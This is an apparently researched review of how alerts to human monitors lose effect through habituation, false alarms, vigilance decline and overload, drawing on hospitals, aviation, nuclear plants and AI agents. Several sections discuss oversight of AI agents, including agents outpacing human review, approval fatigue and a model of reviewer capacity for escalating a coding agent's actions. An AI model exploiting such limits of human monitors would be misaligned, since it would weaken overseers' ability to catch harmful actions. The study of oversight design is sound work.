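# Alerting People Who Monitor Fast Automated Systems, and Whether Alerts Lose Their Effect with Repetition

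## What alerts to human monitors do and how they can lose their effect

An alert is any signal meant to draw a person's attention to a state or event in an automated system. Hospital wards, power plants, railways and trading floors have relied on alerts for decades, and users of AI agents have begun to rely on them more recently. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task in many steps, often with access to files, accounts or other software. In each of these settings, a detector triggers the alert. The detector may be as simple as a lower limit on a patient's heart rate or as complicated as a second AI model. The monitor is the person who watches the system and may intervene, not the device.

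Alerts exist because nobody can watch everything all the time. They also repeat, hundreds of times a day in intensive care, so it is natural to suspect that people respond less well to the thousandth alert than to the tenth. This suspicion combines several claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Alerts mostly help people notice a cue, which is only one of the things an effective intervention requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The right cue has to be available in time, and the person has to notice it and read it correctly. The person then needs the authority and skill to act, and some action that can still help. A nurse may hear an alarm without knowing what it means, and an operator may understand an alarm but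 lack permission to stop the machine.

### Before, during or after the action

A monitor can approve an action before it happens, watch while the system acts, or review the record afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a "gate", because the process produces nothing without that person's contribution, and the live watcher a "switch", because the system runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels puts a computer that acts when a human approves right next to one that acts unless a human objects in time, as if the difference were small. For alerts it is large. If the monitor at a switch ignores an alert, the action goes ahead. At a gate, ignoring the alert only delays the action, and the danger is instead that the monitor will approve it carelessly.

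How much time passes does not determine which position a person holds. If a reviewer reads a day's decisions in one batch before anyone releases them, Baum and Laux still count that as live oversight with a delay, because the reviewer can stop a decision from taking effect. One person can also hold several positions. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the human must confirm each lane change and can override the choice of route, but cannot correct an emergency braking manoeuvre because it is over too soon. Someone can only adjust the trigger distances for braking in advance.

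Daily work is rather different for people who review a system's output after the fact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. Their feedback could at most improve later answers, because students had already received the ones under review.

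The label for a human monitor's position can mislead. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the exchange is "notification rather than control", and that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that build, defend and test software, describes people drifting over time from approving each action, to watching a stream of actions, to receiving a summary. The paper predicts that organisations will remove the human approval step when a system repairs security flaws in seconds, because the step becomes a bottleneck.

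### Alarms, dashboards, approval prompts, sound and touch

An alarm is an alert that calls for prompt action, such as the sound a bedside monitor makes when a patient's heart rate drops below a set limit.

A dashboard shows the state of the system continuously, and the human monitor decides when to look. In the radiology case that Gaube and colleagues work through, clinical safety officers consult dashboards that summarise trends in the AI tool's false positives and missed findings. Dashboards cannot wear people out with interruptions, but people may not read them.

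An approval prompt halts an action until a person allows or refuses it, which works for an expense claim but not for driving a car. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents, includes sample code that checks whether the amount of an expense claim is valid, reports that the claim awaits approval, and pauses for up to seven days. The guide also covers waits of months or longer.

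Alerts that use sound or touch reach people who are looking elsewhere. Some cars drive themselves under limited conditions and issue a request for the driver to take over when a situation falls outside those limits. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* lists the usual forms of this request as a box on a screen, a voice, a vibration, or a combination. Drivers feel more urgency when the wording is "Danger, take over" than when it is "Please take over". *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that purely visual requests carry a lot of information but become less effective when another task already occupies the driver's eyes.

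An alert can belong to more than one of these families, because sound and touch are channels, while "alarm" and "approval prompt" describe the response required. The bedside alarm, for example, is also a sound.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between an alert and the last moment when intervention still helps. Suppose an automated system acts once every two seconds, and its monitor needs 30 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and stop the system. The system takes 15 actions in that time. If the damage becomes irreversible at the fifth action, ten seconds after the alert, the time budget is ten seconds and even an attentive monitor stops the system 20 seconds too late. If repetition has dulled the monitor so that noticing takes 20 seconds longer, the system takes 25 actions before the monitor stops it, instead of 15.

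The designer of such a system could raise the alert earlier, slow the system down, or hold every action for approval. Holding every action leaves none unchecked, but at 30 seconds a decision the system completes at most 120 actions an hour instead of 1,800. A compromise is to hold only some actions. If the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to a person for a decision, is 1 per cent, the monitor reviews 18 of every 1,800 actions, which takes about nine minutes. The other 1,782 proceed without anyone seeing them first, so safety depends on whether the detector picked the right 18.

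*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes the time budget, which is how long the car gives the driver to take over, from the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. In an analysis of 520 cases from the research literature, study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72.

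Liang and colleagues stress that averages are a poor guide to a safe budget, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. If, for example, four monitors need 20 seconds each and a fifth needs 70, the mean is 30 seconds, but a 30-second budget is too short for one person in five. The review finds that takeovers go better once the budget exceeds the time a driver needs, but worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. An earlier alert also gives people more time but requires the detector to act on weaker evidence, and I think this tradeoff is unavoidable in most systems.

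When people cannot act in time, the only option left is to let the machine act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified this problem in 1978. Its *Item B-17* concerns a time criterion for safety-related actions by plant operators, including whether the plant should trigger those actions automatically. In its guidance on fires in nuclear plants, the NRC asks for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the manual actions as far as possible. It also asks that staff have enough time to finish those actions before the fire has consequences.

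### Four causes of a weaker response

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that can't be explained by tiredness or sensory fatigue. Psychologists have formal criteria for it. People can habituate to an alert tone even if it has signalled a real problem every time.

The cry-wolf effect, by contrast, occurs when people respond more slowly or less often because earlier alerts proved false. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes how frequent false alarms reduce staff's confidence in the alarm system until they ignore even an alarm that signals a real medical problem. This is partly reasonable learning, because if the positive predictive value of the alerts (the share that report a real problem) is very low, going to another patient first may usually be the better choice.

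The vigilance decrement can occur without repeated alerts, such as during a quiet shift when nothing has happened on the dashboard for hours. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines it as a decline in the likelihood of noticing rare but relevant events as a person watches continuously.

Overload sets in when alerts arrive faster than the monitor can handle them. If each alert takes 30 seconds to handle and a new one arrives every 20 seconds, the monitor will have handled 120 of 180 alerts after an hour, with 60 still waiting, even if the monitor is awake and trusts every alert. Monitors' capacity also varies. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, which draws on interviews with intensive care nurses, reports that newcomers struggled because they lacked experience. With practice and a supportive team, nurses came to meet the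 demand, but they could become overloaded when staffing or support fell short. AI agents make overload worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene as one of the ways such systems fail.

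Suppose a bedside device signals a dangerously slow heartbeat at four in the morning, and the nurse on duty does not respond for five minutes. She may have heard that tone so often, for both real emergencies and trivial events, that she no longer noticed it. She may have noticed it but assumed a loose electrode, because that had caused the last six alarms from that bed. She may have missed the flashing number after watching the central screens for hours on a silent night. Or two other patients' alarms may have gone off in the same minute, and she was already at one of their beds.

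A log that records only when the alarm sounded and when the nurse responded looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would want to know how often alarms from that bed had been false, how long the nurse had been on watch, what else was sounding, and ideally whether an unfamiliar tone would have roused her. Even then, staff at a hospital with many false alarms hear more repetition, have more reason to distrust alarms and have more work, so a poor response record there is not enough to identify which of these caused it.

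### What "alarm fatigue" leaves unclear

All of this is commonly called alarm fatigue. Michels and colleagues reviewed 32 publications on it to find a shared definition, but a significant portion described it only loosely or gave no formal definition. They propose a working definition that combines sensory overload, emotional strain, gradual desensitisation and reduced responsiveness. Other medical papers define it differently. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* defines alarm fatigue as a lack of response due to excessive numbers of alarms, which covers both overload and desensitisation, and separately links false alarms to apathy and mistrust. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* discusses desensitisation, distrust and a loss of vigilance over time, all in a single paragraph.

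"Alarm fatigue" is harmless enough as a name for a problem on the ward, but close to circular as an explanation. If it means responding less to alarms, it cannot also be the reason people respond less. The vagueness also matters in practice, because the term covers different problems that need different remedies. A more accurate detector should help against cry-wolf learning but do little for a monitor who has been staring at a quiet screen for six hours. Shorter watches might help that monitor without reducing overload.

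Michels and colleagues report one study in which staff with more than ten years' experience had more alarm fatigue, and others in which more experienced staff had less. Experience could plausibly increase fatigue by adding years of repetition and reduce it by making each alert quicker to handle. A single fatigue score would combine these two effects, which may explain some of the inconsistency in the findings.

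Some poor responses have causes other than these four. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires, so a person may notice an alert but no longer know what to do. Poor motivation is another cause, and a louder signal would not fix it. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed disliked how repetitive the work was and could not see whether their feedback changed anything.

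### Measuring the response

Researchers need measures that do not assume why an alert lost its effect. They can measure the detection rate, which is the share of real problems the monitor notices; the response time, from the alert to the monitor's first deliberate action; and the share of alerts acted on. For approval prompts, the most important measure is the share of harmful actions approved. Hospital studies use questionnaires more often than any of these. Of the 27 measurements that Michels and colleagues counted, 16 were questionnaires or scales, and only six were observations of behaviour or direct measurements. Questionnaires are useful for learning how people feel about alarms, but they do not show what people do when one sounds.

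Any single behavioural measure can mislead on its own. A monitor can achieve a perfect detection rate by treating every small change as an emergency. If people act on a smaller share of alerts over time, they may be tuning out, or they may have correctly learned which alerts need no action. Responding to every alert doesn't prove that someone is vigilant either. Trains have long carried devices that require the driver to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals, and *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* reports that drivers can develop a habit of responding automatically, even when their vigilance has dropped.

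Approval rates are the easiest figure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This surely happens, but a high approval rate does not prove it. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful monitor reads every request and refuses the ten harmful ones, while a careless monitor reads none and refuses ten at random. Both approve 99 per cent of requests, but the careless monitor approves an average of 9.9 of the ten harmful ones and the careful monitor approves none.

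Faas and colleagues argue that an approval gate provides no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux argue that a monitor who watches and deliberately does nothing is still providing oversight, because that person would have stopped a defective output. They are writing about live monitoring, but their reasoning also applies to a careful approver, whose long run of approvals may simply mean that the system behaved well. To tell careful approval from routine approval, someone has to know which requests were harmful, either by planting test cases among the real ones or by auditing the decisions afterwards. If harmful requests are rare, the resulting estimate will be coarse. With only ten in the sample, one mistake changes the measured detection rate by ten percentage points.

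## What theory predicts about repeated alerts

When harm is rare, it is hard to audit a monitor or to build a detector whose alerts are worth answering. A detector converts what it measures into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory is the standard account of such decisions. Harmful events score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions of scores overlap. An alert on a harmful event is a hit, and silence on one is a miss. An alert on a harmless event is a false alarm, and silence on one is a correct rejection.

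Lowering the alert threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector, one whose readings during real problems lie farther from its readings during normal operation. The distance between the averages of these two sets of readings, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

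Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The monitor then receives 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones a day. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is about 4 per cent, so the monitor handles roughly 23 alerts for every harmful action the detector catches.

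An error rate of 2 per cent sounds small, but it applies to 9,990 harmless actions, while the 90 per cent applies to only ten. In general, if *h* is the share of harmful events that the detector flags, *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, and *b* the share of all events that are harmful:

positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same detector would raise 900 true alerts and 180 false ones, and its predictive value would be 83 per cent. A vendor therefore can't state a product's predictive value without knowing how common harmful actions are where the customer will use it.

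The designer can still move the threshold. If both spreads of scores are bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.3, which allows settings such as these:

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | False alarms a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 1,563 | 0.6% |
| Middle (the example) | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| High | 6 | 10 | 37% |

Catching nearly all of the last tenth of harmful actions adds more than 1,300 false alarms a day. At the high setting, most alerts are still false, and four in ten harmful actions trigger no alert.

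### When an alert is worth answering

Let *p* be the positive predictive value, *L* the loss that a response avoids if the alert is true, and *C* the loss that responding itself causes. The average loss is *pL* from ignoring an alert and *C* from answering it. The monitor should answer when *pL* exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*.

With a predictive value of 4 per cent, answering alerts is worthwhile if the loss avoided by answering a true alert is more than about 23 times the effort of a check. If each check takes a minute and an undetected harmful action takes an hour to repair, the monitor spends 209 minutes a day on checks and saves 540 minutes of repairs. If a repair takes only ten minutes, the same checks save 90 minutes, and the monitor would do better to ignore every alert. The rule also covers alerts that come too late. Once the time budget has run out, a response avoids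 no loss, so *L* is zero however accurate the detector is.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. It puts the cost of a response at $60, for six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10, and the loss at $600, for three sheep. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to 90 per cent of his warnings may then be false. The villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three false alarms, which are very little evidence of how often he is right. If one cry in ten were true, the first three would all be false 73 per cent of the time.

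Monitors of real systems have the same difficulty learning what an alert is worth. Someone who answers 20 alerts a day from the detector in the example will see no true alert on about two days in five. Answering alerts also takes the monitor's time, while the loss from ignoring a true one may fall on someone else, which would give the monitor a personal reason to answer too few.

Ignoring some alerts can be rational even when alerts as a whole are worth answering. Suppose that 109 of the 209 daily alerts come from a routine backup job and include one true alert, while the other 100 include eight. If a check counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed harmful action as a loss of 50, an alert is worth checking only when its chance of being true is above 2 per cent. That chance is 0.9 per cent for the backup alerts and 8 per cent for the others. Answering every alert loses 209 units, answering none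 loses 450, and answering only the other 100 loses 150, including 50 for the harmful action that the monitor knowingly risks missing.

Workload also affects *C*, the cost of responding. Roulston and Smith treat it as mostly an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever the responder would otherwise have done. For a nurse with two alarms sounding, that may be the other patient's care. So nurses who respond to fewer alarms on a busy shift may be reacting sensibly to a higher *C*.

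The people who set thresholds face a related problem, because the threshold affects whether anyone listens. If everyone always complied, the best threshold would be *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith instead suppose that people comply less when the threshold is low, because a low threshold produces more false alarms. In their simplest version every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold *w*. The average cost, as a fraction of the loss, is then:

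1/2 + *wc*(1 − *w*) − *w*(1 − *w*²)/2

Here *c* is *C*/*L*. The first term, 1/2, is the average loss if nobody ever responds, the middle term is the cost of responding, and the last is the loss that responses avoid. When *c* is very small, the middle term is close to zero and the total is lowest at *w* = 1/√3, or 58 per cent. That is close to the 60 per cent threshold that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, a threshold that looks far too high if one assumes full compliance.

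Roulston and Smith also vary how strongly people react to false alarms. Raising the threshold cuts average costs by more than half in the most favourable case, but by less than 5 per cent when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. They acknowledge that the true relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood, so the model can explain why a high threshold might be sensible, but designers can't use it to decide what the threshold should be.

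### Compliance and reliance

An alert system also affects what people do when it is silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (staying at ease when none does).

A rational monitor would base compliance on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. In the example, 9,791 actions pass without an alert and one of them is harmful, so the negative predictive value is 99.99 per cent. The monitor therefore has excellent grounds for relaxing between alerts, even though the grounds for believing any single alert are weak. Checking a random silent action would be worthwhile only if the loss avoided were more than 9,791 times the burden of the check.

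The two kinds of detector error should then have separate effects. False alarms reduce the positive predictive value and should make people comply less, while misses reduce the negative predictive value and should make people check more on their own. In practice, people may not distinguish between the two effects, and they may not weigh alerts correctly. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, for example, students kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

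This matters for measurement because a log of responses to alerts records only compliance. Two people may each answer half of their alerts, even though one checks the dashboard every few minutes and the other never looks at it. If the detector misses a problem, only the person who checks the dashboard has a chance of catching it.

### What counts as habituation

The rule for responding gives a rational monitor no reason to slow down just because the same tone has sounded many times. Habituation is a reason to expect slower responses, but psychologists have strict criteria for the term. Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. Some 40 years later, researchers made minor amendments to the list and added a tenth characteristic (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019, *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*). *Habituation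 Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) contains the revised list.

A response that has habituated recovers, at least partly, if the stimulus stops for a while. The decline is to some degree specific to the stimulus, so a different tone still gets a response. After a novel stimulus the response to the old one also revives, which is known as dishabituation. The rest of the list concerns the speed and depth of the decline, and several items have plain implications for alerts:

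- The response falls faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and a very intense stimulus may produce no visible decline at all.
- Repetition continues to have an effect after the response has reached its lowest level, for instance by delaying recovery.
- With each round of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster or further than before.
- A novel stimulus loses its reviving power when it is repeated.
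- Some of the decline can last for days or weeks, which is the characteristic that Rankin and colleagues added.

By these criteria, a quiet chime that sounds every two minutes should lose its effect sooner than a loud alarm that sounds twice a day. A weekend away from the alerts should restore some of the lost effect, but each later weekend should restore less.

The strict test for habituation requires two observations after a response has shrunk with repetition, a larger response to a new stimulus and a larger response to the old one when it returns. *The mechanism of dishabituation* (2014) reports an experiment in which 24 students heard ten identical tones, one tone of a different pitch, and then the original tone again, at intervals of 13 to 15 seconds. Electrodes on their fingers recorded small changes in skin conductance, a sign that a sound has caught a person's attention. The response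 shrank over the ten tones, grew for the new tone, and was larger for the returning old tone than it had been just before the interruption. The response to the new tone rules out a general inability to respond. It doesn't rule out fatigue in the ear limited to the original pitch, but the revived response to the old tone does.

Theorists disagree about why the old response revives. In *Habituation* (1970), Groves and Thompson drew on experiments with the leg reflex of spinal cats and the startle response of rats. They proposed that repetition sets off two independent processes, habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitisation, which strengthens it. On their account, dishabituation is a burst of sensitisation in which the novel stimulus arouses the animal and makes it respond more to everything. The Russian psychologist Sokolov held that the novel stimulus disrupts habituation itself.

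The experiment with the students favours Sokolov's theory, because the size of the revived response did not correlate significantly with the rise in arousal (0.21 when the students had no task and 0.17 when they counted the tones). With only 24 people, though, either figure is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The experiment also measured skin conductance, which is quite different from the deliberate action that matters on a ward or at an approval gate.

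Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues show in simulations how the Sometimes Opponent Processes model can produce all ten characteristics. The model represents a stimulus as many elements, all inactive at first. When the stimulus occurs, it activates 80 per cent of the inactive elements. These soon enter a refractory state, in which the stimulus cannot reactivate them, and then slowly become inactive again. If the stimulus is repeated after 32 time steps, only about 48 per cent of the elements are inactive, so the second response is about half the size of the first. After roughly 250 steps, nearly all the elements have recovered.

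The model explains longer-lasting habituation by a link between the stimulus and the place where it occurs. The surroundings lead the person to expect the tone, and the expectation puts some elements into the refractory state before the tone sounds. A nurse's response to the tone would then recover only partly after two weeks' holiday, because the ward is a cue for it. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it developed.

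*Habituation as optimal filtering* explains habituation by its purpose rather than its mechanism. The plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when something touches them, which reduces photosynthesis, and it reopens them in steady rain. An organism should respond defensively only if the stimulus indicates a threat, and harmless repetition is evidence that it does not. If that is right, habituation resembles the cry-wolf effect more closely than the textbook definitions suggest, since both involve learning that a signal can be ignored. It is still useful to distinguish them, because only the cry-wolf effect requires the monitor to find out that alerts were false.

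### Telling the causes apart

Each cause of a weaker response has its own remedy, so an experimenter can test for a cause by applying its remedy. The table gives the predictions for an experiment that makes one change at a time.

| Change | If the cause is habituation | If the cause is the cry-wolf effect | If the cause is the vigilance decrement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New look or sound, same detector | Response returns | Response stays weak | Brief improvement at most |
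| More of the alerts are true, with the same number and look | Response stays weak | Response returns gradually | Little change |
| Rest from watching | Response returns at least partly | Response stays weak | Response returns |

A break is the least specific test, because recovery after a pause is also a criterion of habituation. An experimenter could separate habituation from a decline in vigilance by letting one group rest while another keeps watching for the same length of time without alerts. Both groups would recover from habituation, but only the rested group would recover its vigilance. The rested group should stay in the same room, since habituation can depend on the setting.

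Changing an alert's appearance may also affect more than habituation. Monitors who see a redesigned alert may assume that it has a better detector and start trusting it again, which would reduce the cry-wolf effect for as long as they believed this. The experimenter can tell them that the detector is the same. A striking new sound may also wake up a drowsy monitor. In the dispute over dishabituation, Groves and Thompson hold that a novel stimulus works by raising arousal. If they are right, a revived response is weak evidence that the monitor's vigilance had not lapsed. Designers have applied the same principle in polymorphic warnings, which change appearance each time they are shown.

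Better accuracy usually means fewer alerts, and therefore less repetition and less work. If the designer in the earlier example halves the false alarms, the daily total falls from 209 to 109. Any improvement in people's responses could then come from restored trust, slower habituation or relief from overload. To isolate the effect of accuracy, a test has to keep the total constant and replace false alerts with true ones, which is easy in a laboratory but nearly impossible in a hospital. This also makes real problems more common, which slightly changes a task that depends on spotting rare events. The natural test for overload is to spread the same alerts more evenly or add a second person to monitor them, without changing the alerts' accuracy or appearance.

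Signal detection theory can also help identify the cause, because a monitor who approves or refuses requests is performing a detection task. Suppose a fresh monitor refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, and a week later refuses only 70 per cent of the harmful ones. If refusals of harmless requests have dropped to 1 per cent, d′, which measures how well the monitor tells harmful requests from harmless ones, is still about 2.9. The monitor has only become more reluctant to refuse, as one would expect from someone who has learned that most requests are fine. If refusals of harmless requests remain at 5 per cent, d′ has fallen to about 2.2, so the monitor has become worse at telling the two apart. Simple distrust is then a less likely explanation, but habituation, tiredness and overload all remain possible.

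### A reviewer who tires

Some models skip the separate causes and describe their combined effect with a single curve. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, does this for a human reviewer who approves or refuses the actions of an AI coding agent. A guard, which is a detector that uses fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold proceed automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action depends on *l*, the number of reviews so far:

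*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*))

*C* here stands for the reviewer's capacity, not the cost of responding. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, *r*_min, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 60 per cent at the 45th and the minimum of 20 per cent at the 65th.

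Turan applied the model to 125 actions. When the guard sent all of them to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the harmful ones got through. The fewest got through, 42 per cent, when the guard escalated 64 per cent of the actions. At that rate, the guard sends 80 actions and lets some harmful ones pass without review, but the reviewer does only 16 reviews at their lowest reliability, compared with 61 under full escalation. With a capacity of 10, the best rate was again 64 per cent, and 56 per cent of harmful actions got through, compared with 69 per cent under full escalation. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72 per cent, and 22 per cent got through, compared with 39 per cent under full escalation.

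The case for escalating less depends entirely on the reviewer's performance declining with fatigue. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary review and 50 to letting through an action that someone should have blocked. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty would be to escalate almost everything. The rule for responding similarly favours answering even doubtful alerts when the potential loss is large.

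Turan assumed that decline without measuring any human reviewer, and says that the benefit of escalating less follows from the assumed curve. That benefit depends heavily on the slope. A reviewer who lost 0.1 percentage points per review, instead of two, would miss only about 4 per cent of harmful actions while reviewing all 125 actions, if the harmful ones were evenly spread. Sending just 80 would then probably do more harm than good, because at least three of the 83 harmful actions in the set would bypass the reviewer, and more would if the guard were weak.

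The proportion of harmful actions is also unusual. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 count as harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in the earlier example. Turan alone decided which actions were harmful. When three language-model personas labelled the same actions, the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe and the cautious one only 45, so reviewers would often disagree about whether an alert was false.

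In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 actions a day are harmful. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and doesn't recover until the next morning, and the harmful actions are spread evenly through the day, then in the model the high threshold is safer than the middle one, despite being less sensitive. At the middle threshold, the reviewer receives 209 alerts and catches only about three of the nine true ones. The detector misses the tenth harmful action, so nearly seven go ahead. At the high threshold, the reviewer receives only 16 alerts, never tires, and catches all six true ones, so only the four harmful actions that the detector missed go ahead.

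If a short rest after every 25 alerts restored the reviewer completely, the 209 alerts would take nine sessions. The reviewer would catch all nine true alerts, and only one harmful action would go ahead. The middle threshold would then be much safer than the other. Turan's curve depends on the total number of reviews so far and has no term for recovery, although recovery after a pause is among the best-established features of habituation. Turan proposes measuring the curve in a study of real reviewers.

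## Experiments comparing visual, sound and touch alerts, and dashboards

People can tire of an alert only if they notice it, so the first question is which signals busy people notice. Most experiments on this question used pilots, drivers or hospital staff in simulators, or students in a laboratory.

### Signals at the edge of vision

The autopilot of a modern airliner sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot, for example because of a sensor reading. A cockpit display shows the change as text, which works like a dashboard because pilots learn of the change only if they look. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two simulator experiments that compared this text with other signals. Flight instructors flew a simulated airliner, with a workload that ranged from almost nothing to managing the automation. They also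 had to watch for unexpected mode changes and other events, such as nearby traffic.

Nikolic and Sarter tested signals designed for peripheral vision, which is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. These draw the eyes involuntarily. Some pilots saw a more conspicuous version of the usual text, and others saw a strip across the bottom of both screens. Pilots detected more mode changes with either signal than with the ordinary text, and they flew and spotted traffic just as well. They used colour to identify which of two kinds of change had occurred, and misidentified only one of 576 changes.

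Even so, these pilots missed many changes. A likely reason is that people detect far fewer signals when the background is moving and contains objects of a similar colour, as Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found in a later experiment. Most modern flight decks have such backgrounds, so pilots may miss a flash that would be easy to see on an empty screen. Stress and heavy workload can also narrow the useful field of view, although this seems to affect pilots less than people who are not practised in watching several displays.

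### Fixed panels, scrolling lists and deviations at a glance

Control-room operators may face dozens of alarms at once. A fixed panel gives each alarm its own tile in a fixed place, so an experienced operator can recognise patterns of lit tiles. But the panel takes up a lot of wall and does not show which alarm came first. A scrolling list shows the order and has room for details, but new messages push old ones out of sight. If the screen holds 30 messages and three arrive every second, each message stays visible for ten seconds.

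The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared three alarm formats: tiles alone, tiles with a message list, and alarms built into the displays that operators use to run the plant. It also varied how far the system reduced the number of alarms and whether it suppressed less important ones, for eight combinations in all. Varying these factors together was sensible because a list that is unusable with 300 messages may work well with 30.

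In a trial described in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, a display's effectiveness depended on the strategy operators used with it. For instance, an operator could leave the alarm list unfiltered and acknowledge alarms one at a time, instead of narrowing the list to one area of equipment. A comparison of two displays may therefore partly measure how well each suits operators' existing habits.

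Some displays can help an operator see a problem developing well before it reaches the alarm limit. Suppose a panel has 12 dials, each with a different normal reading. If the designer turns the dials so that every needle points straight up when its reading is normal, one tilted needle stands out, and the operator doesn't have to remember 12 numbers. But somebody still has to look at the panel, and a slowly drifting needle lacks the sudden movement that attracts peripheral vision.

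### Vibration

In 1999, Sklar and Sarter gave flight instructors a small vibrating device to wear on the wrist during the same kind of simulated flight. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that 21 instructors took part, in three equal groups. One group had only the usual visual cues, another had only the vibration, and the third had both.

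The instructors with only visual cues noticed 83 per cent of the mode changes, and those in the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. With the vibration, the pilots also responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second sooner. According to Sarter, the advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest.

Saving a second matters mainly when pilots have little time to respond. The missed changes are more serious, because extra time doesn't help a pilot who never notices the change. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only seven pilots. Both vibration groups noticed almost every change, so the experiment cannot show whether adding the visual cue to the vibration helps.

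A vibration on the inner wrist signalled one kind of mode change and a vibration on the outer wrist another. Pilots noticed the vibrations more reliably than the other signals, but misinterpreted seven of 168, or about 4 per cent, a slightly higher rate than with the coloured visual signals. Both error rates are low, but pilots had to distinguish only two messages, and vibrations on the wrist probably could not convey 20.

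Pilots sometimes failed to feel the wrist device when they were using that arm, for example to work the aircraft's controls. Sarter also warned that the flight deck's vibration might interfere. A wrist alert may therefore be least reliable when the person monitoring is handling a problem by hand. A designer could reduce that risk by putting the device on a part of the body that moves less.

### Urgent sounds

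The pitch, speed or tone quality of a sound can convey how serious a problem is. The main standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, relies partly on speed. A high-priority alarm has three pulses followed by two more, and plays twice in quick succession. A medium-priority alarm has three slower pulses. A low-priority signal can be a single tone or a "ding-dong".

Edworthy, Reid and colleagues, in *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*, tested whether 194 people, many of them students, could learn a set of ten sounds that included one medium-priority and one low-priority signal. Participants recognised the medium-priority signal 95 per cent of the time. Recognition of the low-priority signal rose from 70 per cent in the first round to 91 per cent in the tenth. People can evidently learn to identify a signal's priority, but this experiment did not test whether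 they act faster on the more urgent signal.

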